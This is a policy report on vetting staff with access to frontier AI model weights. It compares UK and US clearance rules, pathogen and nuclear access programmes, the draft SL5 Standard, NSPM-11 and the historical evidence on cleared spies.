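British vetting relies much less on citizenship. The government's vetting service normally expects three years' residence in the United Kingdom for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check, which allows regular access to Secret material, and ten for Developed Vetting, which allows regular access to Top Secret. These periods are guidelines, and departments have some discretion. Vetting officers need a record they can check, and recent arrivals have little record in Britain.

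An Indian engineer who had worked in London for six years would meet the usual residence requirement for a UK Security Check. The same engineer in San Francisco could not get a US clearance without first becoming a citizen. A British citizen returning to London after ten years in California might have trouble getting a Security Check because of the time spent abroad.

Britain still reserves some posts for British citizens, including those in its intelligence agencies, and marks some documents as restricted to citizens of particular countries. Long residence doesn't remove foreign pressure, since someone can live in London for a decade while their parents remain in Tehran. But it is a better guide than nationality to how much investigators can find out about a person. The American order applies the same idea by requiring ten years of checkable history for a Limited Access Authorization.

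An AI company could apply a residence test to its most sensitive jobs more easily than a citizenship test, because many of its foreign employees studied in the United States and have lived there for years. A residence test would still delay people the company recruited directly from abroad.

### What discrimination law allows

American companies cannot simply adopt a nationality ban themselves. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, in hiring and in the conditions of a job. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that Title VII allows employers to refuse to hire non-citizens unless the refusal has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. A rule that singled out people from China would be much harder to defend than one that applied to every non-citizen.

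A rule against employing any non-citizens conflicts with the Immigration and Nationality Act, which forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status when they hire or dismiss people. The Act protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. An older civil rights law may protect those workers, but federal courts have disagreed about whether it applies to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

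Both statutes have security exceptions, but only for requirements set by the government. Title VII lets an employer reject someone who doesn't meet a national security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration law lets an employer require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract does. An AI company can therefore require citizenship for work on a classified contract. The exceptions don't apply to engineers who work on its commercial weights, because no law requires them to be citizens. Title VII also allows national-origin requirements that are necessary to a business, but courts read that exception narrowly.

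Some companies have cited export law as a reason for hiring only citizens and permanent residents. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for discouraging refugees and people with asylum from applying, arguing that export rules treat them like citizens. The department moved to drop the case in 2025, so no court ruled on that argument. General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle claims that its export checks had led it to discriminate against non-citizens.

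The June directive ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees, which temporarily gave it a strong defence if any of them complained. OpenAI received no such order and would have taken a legal risk by copying the restriction. The senators' question about which roles AI companies close to Chinese nationals is awkward because a company that had closed some without a government requirement might be admitting to discrimination by answering.

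A company takes less legal risk if it asks everyone in a sensitive role the same questions about foreign contacts, travel and finances, though state privacy law limits how it may investigate the answers. Employees with relatives abroad will still fail such checks more often, and a company that rejects many people from one country may have to show that the questions are relevant to the job.

### China's limits on its own researchers

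Chinese officials seem to worry about the same kind of leak. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about Chinese progress. According to the report, there was no outright ban, but people who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Reports soon followed that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, was restricting some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding some of their passports.

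These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources and concern people who live and work in China. They still give some support to the claim that the Chinese state would put pressure on researchers abroad, since a government that controls who may leave can also delay a visitor who has come home. A Chinese engineer at an American AI company may be most exposed on a trip to see family. The company can ask the engineer to leave work devices behind and to report any approach by officials, but it can do little to help if the Chinese government does not let the engineer leave.

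## Government vetting for work with dangerous materials

Clearances protect government secrets, and export rules restrict access by nationality. The US government also vets private employees because of what they can access, even when the work isn't secret. A university microbiologist needs federal approval to handle anthrax bacteria, and a contractor's electrician needs a background check to walk through a nuclear power plant unescorted. Clearances don't cover commercial model weights because the government doesn't own them, but this kind of vetting doesn't require government ownership.

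### Pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with the Agriculture Department, regulates a list of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins known as select agents. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits a laboratory from giving anyone access to a select agent until the program has approved that person. Access includes being able to get hold of the agent, so a cleaner who could open the freezer needs approval or an approved escort, unless the laboratory adds extra locks or moves the samples.

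An employee called the Responsible Official first names someone with a legitimate need for access. That person fills in a form and gives fingerprints, and the FBI searches electronic records for facts that disqualify them by statute. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, these include a conviction or pending indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, unlawful presence in the country, a dishonourable discharge, and commitment to a mental institution. Members of terrorist organisations are also disqualified, as are citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents.

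The program must refuse anyone who matches the list. It does not weigh the whole person, as a clearance adjudicator would, so a conviction from thirty years ago counts as much as one from last year. The program may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. A disqualified person who knowingly breaks the ban on possessing these agents faces up to ten years in prison under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

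The FBI's check is quick by clearance standards. The FBI had 3,855 applications waiting in November 2003, but by the end of 2004 it was routinely finishing them within 45 days. Applicants have no access to the materials while they wait, and approval lasts at most three years. A refused applicant can appeal in writing within 180 days but stays barred in the meantime.

Foreign nationals who are lawfully in the United States can get approval to work with dangerous materials such as anthrax unless their country is on the list of terrorism sponsors. China is not on the list, so a Chinese citizen on a valid visa can get this approval, but cannot get a clearance to read Confidential documents about anthrax.

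The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported denying access to 18 people in 2024. The check therefore excludes some applicants, but this figure doesn't measure how many dangerous people had nothing on record for the FBI to find.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked since 1980 at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

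Even if the FBI was wrong about the letters, Ivins's history shows how vetting can fail. A panel of behavioural experts who studied his psychiatric records concluded that he had a long history of mental illness, which would have ruled out a Secret clearance had officials known of it. Officials could have obtained the medical records that contained this information. In 2000 Ivins also described paranoid and delusional thoughts in emails to a colleague.

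The FBI's records check for people who work with dangerous pathogens began only after the 2001 anthrax attacks. It would probably not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who the FBI concluded was responsible. The check disqualifies people who have been committed to a mental institution, but it doesn't cover outpatient treatment or alarming emails.

After the FBI named Ivins in 2008, officials considered a national reliability programme for biologists, like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended against it in 2009. The board found little evidence that such programmes could predict who would become dangerous, and worried that they would drive scientists out of research on vaccines and treatments. It preferred strengthening local management and encouraging staff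 to report concerns, and suggested shortening the list of select agents or ranking them by risk.

The board's doubts about predicting insider attacks were reasonable, because such attacks are so rare that almost everyone a psychological test flagged would be harmless. But its alternative relied on colleagues speaking up, which is hard to count on after a case in which a colleague had received emails containing warning signs.

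The government settled on a compromise in which the FBI checks the facts about everyone, and employers also judge the character of people who work with the most dangerous agents. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) created a "Tier 1" for the agents with the greatest potential for mass casualties or other devastating effects. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring them afterwards. CDC guidance leaves each laboratory to design its own assessment.

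### Nuclear power plants

The company that runs a nuclear power plant decides whether to grant someone access. The government sets the required checks in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. A company employee called the reviewing official applies them to anyone who will enter protected areas without an escort or who could harm the plant's safety or security by electronic means, including from off site.

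The company needs the applicant's signed consent before it can begin. It confirms the person's identity, questions employers from the past three years, reads the full credit history, and speaks to references who are not close relatives. It also uses fingerprints to check for a criminal record. The applicant then takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose score causes concern and everyone in a critical job, such as reactor operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization* adds drug and alcohol screening, with random drug tests later.

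Vetting continues once someone has access. All staff learn to recognise worrying behaviour in their colleagues, must pass an exam on it, and must report what they see. They must also report their own arrests, and the reviewing official must reconsider their access the same day. Credit and criminal checks are repeated every five years, or every three for critical jobs, such as administering plant computer networks. Managers re-approve the list of people allowed into the most vital areas at least every 31 days.

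The rules set no deadline for a decision, but two requirements limit delays. The information expires for this purpose after 30 days, and if a former employer hasn't answered within three business days, the company must ask someone else. Foreign nationals qualify once the company has confirmed their immigration status. If they have less than seven years of credit history in the United States, the company must also try to get financial records from abroad.

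A rejected applicant can ask for an impartial review, but only by the company's own management. Plant operators share these decisions, so another plant may not admit the person, even under escort, until the person has gone through the whole process again.

The scheme is designed mainly to prevent sabotage, and its required checks don't include foreign contacts, so a patient spy with steady work and good credit could get through. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed dropping the repeated credit checks, which the commission said added little compared with criminal record updates and observation by colleagues. Supervisors who see someone often would no longer have to write an annual review, and plants where no attack could cause a dangerous release could skip the psychological assessment. The commission was acting on a presidential order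 to reduce burdens on the industry, so this isn't a neutral study of what works, but it is still a useful judgement from a regulator with 35 years of experience of the scheme.

### People who handle nuclear weapons

The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program vets people for access to dangerous objects, in addition to the clearance they need for secrets. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, it covers government and contractor staff who work with nuclear explosives, or with the quantities of plutonium and enriched uranium that need the strictest protection. It also covers people who know the weak points in the security of nuclear shipments.

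Candidates must already have a Q clearance, the Energy Department's equivalent of Top Secret. Every year their supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor examines them, a psychologist interviews them, and security staff go through their file. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year and a written psychological test every third year. Some also need a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph. Anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible, and the same rule might exclude some good researchers at AI companies.

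Participants must immediately report any condition that needs medication or treatment. After five consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the program's medical staff before returning to normal duties. The program would have had a better chance than the FBI's records check of noticing Ivins's condition. But it depends heavily on participants' honesty, and the reporting rule may deter some of them from seeking treatment. It would also do little to catch a spy who is healthy and otherwise reliable.

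The senior federal manager at the site, or someone the manager appoints, decides who is certified. The rules set no deadline for the decision, but the candidate first has to wait for a Q clearance, which normally only US citizens can get.

A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from these duties at once, but removal alone is not a reason to stop their pay. If the manager then revokes the certification, the person has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing before an administrative judge. The judge settles any doubt in favour of security and cannot consider evidence that the person has recovered since the decision. The losing side can ask an under secretary to review the result.

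The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating*, published in May 2026, would end the whole program after five years unless the department renewed it. Most regulations in the rule got only one year, but the department gave this one longer because it helps protect nuclear staff, facilities and materials.

### What would count as dangerous material at an AI company

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear and chemical industries, and suggests giving AI developers wider access to government vetting programmes. It classes this as voluntary cooperation, which it rates the least secure of its four approaches because only willing companies would take part. The government can require vetting at laboratories and power plants because they need government permission to operate. AI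 companies don't need a licence to train a model, so compulsory vetting would probably take a new law, and Congress would have to specify when vetting is required.

Access to model weights is the best candidate for this kind of vetting. Tamarack, the invented AI company, could list everyone able to copy the weights, including administrators who could give themselves permission. If it kept the weights on locked-down servers, the list might be a few dozen people. The Human Reliability Program has a rule worth copying. Before adding a job to the program, managers must check whether tighter controls would make vetting unnecessary and, if so, use them where practicable. Tamarack could do the same by taking away a researcher's permission to copy the weights instead of investigating the researcher.

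Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so a theft would show up only in computer logs, which the thief might be able to alter. A theft of plutonium leaves less in the vault, so guards can discover it by weighing what remains. Anthrax is a closer match to weights, because a thief can grow a large stock from a tiny sample without removing any of the laboratory's vials.

This makes vetting before access more important, because withdrawing access later cannot undo a theft. When the select agent program revokes someone's approval, it tells the laboratory to take back keys or change locks, and may recommend checking the inventory. Tamarack could do the same and find every file in place even if someone had copied them. Tamarack would also have trouble using the FBI check for staff in Zurich, because applicants must be physically in the United States.

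Training code is a harder case, and Tamarack could protect itself better by having a second engineer review each change than by vetting everyone who edits the code. One engineer could plant a flaw in a model through the code, and the nuclear plant scheme does cover sabotage and remote workers. But few people at a power plant can change its control systems, whereas almost every researcher at Tamarack changes the code, often daily, so Tamarack would have to vet most of its technical staff.

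Access to an unreleased model is the weakest trigger for vetting. Under the pathogen rules, being able to use an agent counts as possessing it, and by that standard everyone who types a question into the model would need approval. But someone who can only ask questions cannot take the weights, and Tamarack can log what they ask. Officials can list a pathogen because scientists already know what it does, but nobody knows what a new model can do until staff have tested it. The testers would therefore need vetting before there was any evidence that the model was dangerous. Most of the reason for vetting users would also disappear once Tamarack released the model to the public.

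None of these triggers would protect algorithmic insights. A microbiologist who leaves a laboratory still knows how to grow anthrax, but the pathogen scheme can work despite this because the knowledge is of little use without the bacteria, which remain locked up. A researcher who leaves Tamarack may go to work for a rival company or foreign state that already has everything needed to use what they know.

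## Vetting by AI companies themselves

No rules like those for pathogens or reactors cover the people who can copy a frontier model's weights. Each AI company decides whom to trust with them, using only the powers any employer has. Companies have become more careful since 2024. Security specialists have also drafted a private scheme that copies much of the clearance process, but they doubt it is enough to stop the most capable states.

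### What companies do now

Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI, and much of it comes from unnamed people. In late 2026 NDTV carried a Reuters investigation that drew on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Staff also kept much of their research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and Slack, an office chat service. The volume of this material may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

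OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain its model weights. The company had begun restricting access well before the Reuters report. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, retells a mid-2025 *Financial Times* account of "information tenting", the company's term for limiting how many people know about a sensitive project and where they may discuss it. OpenAI also put fingerprint readers on doors and blocked computers from making outside connections without approval. Tenting applies the need-to-know principle and is close to what RAND recommends for algorithmic insights at Level 2.

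The tents seem to have left gaps. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. Vetting would not have prevented the break-in, because the intruders used the accounts of people OpenAI had good reason to trust. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure.

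PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarises *Financial Times* reporting from June 2024, says that Google and OpenAI were screening employees and job candidates more closely. The venture capital firm Sequoia was urging some of the companies it had backed to do the same. Some people in the industry worried that this would encourage xenophobia, since many of the industry's skilled workers have Asian ancestry.

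Counterintelligence, or detecting and thwarting foreign spies, is a newer job at these companies. The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a Reuters story from November 2026, cites the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, which has seen explicit counterintelligence jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia only in the last couple of years. Most of the salaries run from $200,000 to about $500,000. OpenAI, which dismissed an engineer in October after finding a hidden recorder in a conference room, is advertising for a senior security investigator with counterintelligence skills. OpenAI added Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and Anthropic has a former deputy director of the CIA on its national security advisory council. These former officials know how foreign services recruit, but they can no longer check names against their old agencies' files.

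There is less evidence about staff training. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the consultancy Control Risks, told Reuters about teaching executives to recognise approaches that look like chance meetings at a gym or coffee shop. Marinis-Yaqub thought companies still had much to improve. Coaching executives does not prepare researchers, whereas a defence contractor must train all its cleared staff.

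Private companies' security is weakest for their top executives. Aernout Reijmer, former security chief at the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, estimated that 90 per cent of companies ignore the risk of a spy targeting an executive. A recruiter of corporate security chiefs told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over how executives behave. The government does have a veto at a cleared contractor, because the company loses its facility clearance if its senior management official cannot hold a personal clearance.

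Competition also works against caution. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company invests heavily in security. Both can be true, since a company may spend heavily on guards and software while refusing measures that slow researchers down, such as compartments and vetting.

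### The SL5 Standard's five levels

The most developed private scheme is part of the draft SL5 Standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. Contributors included the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though contributors may not endorse all of the draft. The SL5 task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by its parent organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that on the present course AI companies will probably automate their research before they reach SL5.

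The scheme assigns every job a Sensitivity Level (SenL) from 1 to 5, based on how close the job comes to the most protected models and the systems around them. RAND's security levels instead grade a company's defences. The company reviews the grading every year and whenever a job changes. A separate framework document from November 2025 contains the detailed definitions and the criteria for judging what the checks find.

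| Sensitivity Level | Checks by the company | What the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form; interviews with the employee and referees; closer monitoring still | Also giving notice of travel; two-person approval for critical operations |
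| 5 | Disclosure form; interviews; intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also special rules for custodians of weights; restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's questionnaire but checked only against sources a private company may lawfully use. Everyone fills it in, including Level 1 staff who have no contact with models. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at Level 1 and more often at each higher level, with Level 5 staff screened every 13 months. It also screens people again when they move to a more sensitive job or when monitoring turns up something worrying. A new hire may start before the checks finish, but only with extra restrictions.

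Checking every 13 months is more frequent than the repeat checks at nuclear plants, but it falls well short of the government's continuous vetting. An employer that reviews someone's finances at that interval could miss mounting debt for most of a year.

If Tamarack, the invented AI company, copied the SF-86, its version would lack the legal penalty that makes the original useful. A deliberate lie on the real form is a federal crime, but someone who lied to Tamarack would mainly risk dismissal, which is a small penalty for a spy planted by a foreign state. Tamarack would also create a file of its staff's debts, relatives and past drug use, the kind of record that thieves took from the government in 2015. Its whole staff would have to fill in the form, so it might do better to ask people at Levels 1 and 2 for much less information.

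Foreign-contact reporting has a similar weakness. A researcher at Level 3 who shares a house with two Chinese engineers would report them both, but the company could only record the names and ask a few questions. A government officer can check the names against intelligence reports, which is the main reason for collecting them. A company can still learn from patterns, for instance if several employees report approaches from the same consultancy.

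The draft relies less on vetting than on a rule that nobody handles weights alone. Two people, at least one of them a Level 5 custodian, must approve certain operations on protected models. The company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither can unlock anything without the other. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule partly by the limits of private vetting. Under the rule, a state would have to recruit both people, or recruit one and deceive the other, and a company can make that harder by changing who is paired with whom. The rule does not protect algorithmic insights.

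A similar rule applies to rooms with access to the protected network, called "Red Zones". They are built to an adapted version of the standard for secure government rooms, with no windows and no wireless devices. Only people at Level 5 may enter unescorted. Everyone else, including Level 4 staff, needs a Level 5 escort, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

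Read strictly, this makes Level 5 very large. The company develops and trains its models on the protected network, so an ordinary researcher who uses it from a San Francisco office is working in a Red Zone. That researcher would need either the vetting meant for the few custodians of the weights or an escort all day. Tamarack would probably raise most of its research staff to Level 5, which would weaken the reason for having a top level. It could avoid this by letting people at Level 3 or 4 work unescorted in rooms that have no direct access to weights.

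No outside body would check any of this. The company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the Red Zones, and the task force lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. State law could provide some scrutiny. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers of frontier models to report on risks from using those models internally, but set no minimum standard for the plan they describe.

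*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies use risk reports to tell regulators how they vet staff, how many security violations they record and how many people hold each tier of access. That part would stay confidential, because a public account of the defences could help a thief. Regulators could then notice if a company gave half its staff top-tier access, but they would find it harder to judge whether its interviews identify people who pose a risk.

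### What a private employer cannot do

The biggest gap in company vetting is the lack of access to intelligence. A company can confirm that a candidate attended a university and worked where they said, and it can telephone referees. But a foreign service that plants a candidate will have made sure the candidate passes these checks. An intercepted message or a defector's account might expose the candidate, but only governments hold those. Private vetting is therefore better at finding debts, false CVs and criminal records than at finding the planted employees whom RAND's Level 5 (SL5) benchmark is meant to stop.

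Lie-detector tests are mostly unavailable as well. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 forbids most private employers from requiring or requesting one. A narrow exception covers investigations of a specific loss, such as suspected industrial espionage, when there is reason to suspect the employee. The Act does not stop the government from testing its own staff or people who do certain national security work for it under contract. Most clearance holders never take the test either, so AI companies lose less from the restriction than it may seem.

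California law also makes vetting harder in practice, and most frontier AI companies have their headquarters there. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that buys a background report on someone from an outside firm must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all. Just Security reports that he argued "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

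The objection is sound when the candidate is a spy. A copy of the report would show the foreign service which part of the cover story failed, and it could then send someone better prepared. But most people who attract suspicion are innocent, and a copy can show them that the investigator confused them with someone of the same name. Lyons's organisation exists to counter espionage, so it is not surprising that the testimony focused on spies. The law does not stop an employer from rejecting a candidate, but it does make the employer's reasons visible, which weakens security and protects the candidate.

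Other state laws affect monitoring after hiring. Thiergart and colleagues list as possible obstacles California's general privacy law and the Illinois biometric data law, which restricts how companies collect fingerprints. OpenAI reportedly uses fingerprint scanners on its doors. Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard. A private scheme can include these people, which is a major advantage over a clearance that only citizens can get. Tamarack would still have to find out what an employer in Zurich may lawfully ask, and decide whether an employee there with a less complete file should get the same access as one in California with a full file.

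The draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough, and names three kinds of government involvement that companies may also need. One is a classified contract, which would let some staff obtain security clearances, although the rule against stockpiling clearances would exclude people who only work on commercial models. The other two are information shared by the government and a new law passed by Congress.

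### Government help under NSPM-11

In a later wording of the draft, government vetting is the preferred choice rather than a possible supplement. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, which appears to come from a working copy of the standard, sets out two paths for vetting people with unescorted access to the weights. In the first, government investigators and adjudicators vet them under a formal partnership, and the government's own rules on reinvestigation apply. The task force expects this path to give the strongest assurance but says it may depend on new legal authority. The second is the five-level scheme, which companies can adopt alone, though the task force thinks government information would greatly improve it.

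The working copy of the standard is still version 0.1, updated June 4, 2026, according to *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The task force now ranks the vetting options, but its *Open Questions* still includes whether private vetting, the lower-ranked option, can ever be sufficient.

The government path may also be too slow for the task force's timetable, which gives a company six months to switch on SL5. A Top Secret clearance for contractor staff takes about eight months. If vetting under a partnership took as long, a company could meet the timetable only by submitting its custodians' names before anyone had decided that SL5 was necessary.

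The day after that update, President Trump signed a memorandum that takes a first step towards such a partnership. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, better protection for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

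The memorandum requires agencies to develop partnerships, but vetting is only one thing a partnership may include, so agencies could meet the deadline without vetting anybody. The clause doesn't specify whose staff would qualify, which files officials would search or what they would tell the company. The memorandum also doesn't change existing law or budgets, and it creates no right that a company or employee could enforce. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* stresses that the effort is voluntary, like the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse in the executive order of June 2.

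The 120 days ended on October 3. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce the partnerships, and counterintelligence services rarely disclose whom they check, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that nothing had happened. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates its work on advanced AI, held its first meeting later that month. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* quotes the force's chair, Jay Clayton, on the danger of state-sponsored espionage. The force set up a study of AI risks and committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but the listed subjects did not include staff vetting.

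Another clause could bring some company researchers into the ordinary clearance system. It directs the government's personnel office to start setting up a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who can support federal work on AI and national security. Reservists would need a clearance to read classified files for that work. The clearance would cover the work done for the government, and the researcher's employer would gain at most indirect reassurance from knowing that officials had investigated one of its staff.

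### A recommendation without the file

Khawam and Schnabel, who wrote the Just Security article on vetting foreign staff, propose a way to use the memorandum's offer. The government would keep any counterintelligence findings and give the company only a recommendation on whether the person should have access. The company would benefit from intelligence files it is not allowed to read, and the sensitive material would never enter a report that a Californian candidate could request.

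Companies would use the heaviest checks sparingly. For most foreign employees, a company would only confirm immigration status and check the name against government lists of restricted people. Staff who query unreleased models, or who test them for dangerous knowledge of weapons or hacking, would answer questions about their travel, contacts and financial ties abroad. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the company would judge them by an adapted version of the thirteen guidelines for security clearances.

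The FBI's check on people who handle dangerous pathogens is a partial precedent, but in that system the government decides who is approved, and a scientist who is refused can appeal. Under Khawam and Schnabel's plan, the company would decide, based on advice whose reasons it could not see.

If Tamarack asks the government about an engineer born in Shanghai and is advised against giving access, it can't tell whether the reason is an intercepted message naming the engineer or a cousin's job at a state-owned bank. It therefore can't judge whether a milder measure would be enough, such as requiring a second person to approve whatever the engineer does. Tamarack would nearly always follow the advice, because managers wouldn't want to explain later why they ignored it. The government would in effect be making the decision, but the engineer wouldn't get the written reasons that a defence contractor's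 employee would get, which the Pentagon's hearings office sometimes finds to be wrong.

Discrimination law makes this worse for the company. The security exception in Title VII applies only to government requirements, so it would not cover a company that followed a voluntary recommendation. If the advice went against a large share of Tamarack's Chinese-born engineers, they could sue for national-origin discrimination, and Tamarack would have to defend decisions based on a government file it could not read. Congress could fix this by giving companies legal protection when they follow the advice, ideally in exchange for a right of appeal to officials who can read the file.

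Even a favourable answer would mean only that the agencies had found nothing, which may not mean much for a recent graduate from a country where they have few sources. A company would become less safe if it relaxed its two-person rule because the government had approved someone.

Khawam and Schnabel also suggest that Congress override California's disclosure rules, and similar laws elsewhere, for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. Companies could then commission foreign-influence reports from private firms and keep them secret. If Congress adopts only this change, it is a poorer remedy than the recommendation, because private firms still could not search intelligence files and candidates would lose the chance to correct mistakes in the reports. It makes more sense where the government has declined to help, and then only if someone other than the employer can review the report.

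## How well clearances stop insiders

Nobody has run a controlled experiment on whether clearances reduce betrayal by insiders, so the evidence comes mostly from spies who were caught. A clearance could screen out dangerous people, deter cleared people from misbehaving, or help an employer notice when a trustworthy person changes. Most people who propose clearances for AI staff have screening in mind, the use with the weakest evidence.

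### Americans who spied

The Pentagon set up a research centre on personnel security in 1986, after it emerged that the Navy radioman John Walker had spied for about twenty years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a report for that centre, uses public information to cover 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. When their offences began, 138 held a clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown.

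Of the 209 people, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. Of those 186, 134 held a clearance when they started, another ten used a clearance they had once held, and 20 relied on an accomplice's access.

Spies of this kind need secrets, and cleared people are the ones who have them, so these numbers don't show that clearances fail. The rate of betrayal is more informative. By Herbig's count, 37 cleared people began spying between 1990 and 2015. With roughly four million people cleared, that is about one new spy a year for every three million. But the count leaves out uncaught spies and cases that the government kept secret. It also can't show how much vetting lowers the rate, since most people would not betray their country even if nobody had checked them.

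The share of offenders with no clearance rose from 18 per cent among those who began before 1980 to 43 per cent among those who began after 1989. The uncleared offenders included a pizza parlour clerk, a truck driver and a taekwondo instructor. Some worked with a cleared partner, while others passed on unclassified information or export-controlled technology. Part of the increase reflects prosecutors' growing use of laws on economic espionage, export violations and unregistered foreign agents. The increase still matters for AI companies, because their most valuable information is also unclassified.

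### Keeping spies out

*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study from the same centre, covered 150 spies and concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them. Most cleared spies must therefore have decided to spy after the government approved them, so even a perfect initial investigation would have found no plot in their cases.

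The few who did plan ahead could do serious damage. In the mid-1980s, before Ana Montes joined the Defense Intelligence Agency, she was recruited by Marta Rita Velazquez, a fellow student already working for Cuba. Montes became the agency's top official on Cuba and spied for Havana for 17 years. Cuban officers also told Walter Kendall Myers to look for a job with access to classified information, and he obtained Top Secret clearance at the State Department. The government cleared both Montes and Myers, although they were the kind of planted employee that RAND's SL5 benchmark relies on clearances to stop.

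Herbig and Wiskoff did not think the problems listed in the government's clearance guidelines, such as debt or heavy drinking, could predict espionage. They found that 80 per cent of known spies had shown at least one of these problems, but many loyal cleared people have them too, and spies are very rare.

The evidence on foreign ties is stronger. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of the spies with relatives, close contacts or business abroad, against 6 per cent of those without. Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies but about 4 per cent of the population. This supports asking about foreign ties, though most of the spies were born American and the risk was very small even among foreign-born people. The Cato Institute (2021) put the yearly chance of being identified as a spy between 1990 and 2019 at about 1 in 2.2 million for foreign-born people in the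 United States, about six times the chance for the native-born (1 in 13.1 million).

Screening might also work in ways these studies cannot detect. Some would-be spies may never apply, and others may be among the 2 per cent or so of applicants and existing holders whom the Pentagon turns down. The government cannot know which of the people it refused would have spied, so the benefit could be large or close to nothing.

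### The polygraph

Intelligence agencies add a polygraph, which measures heart rate and other bodily reactions while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies of its accuracy, all about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. In those studies, examiners could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening staff is harder because examiners have no incident to ask about and must ask broader questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An honest employee who worries about an old careless remark may react the same way as someone who is lying.

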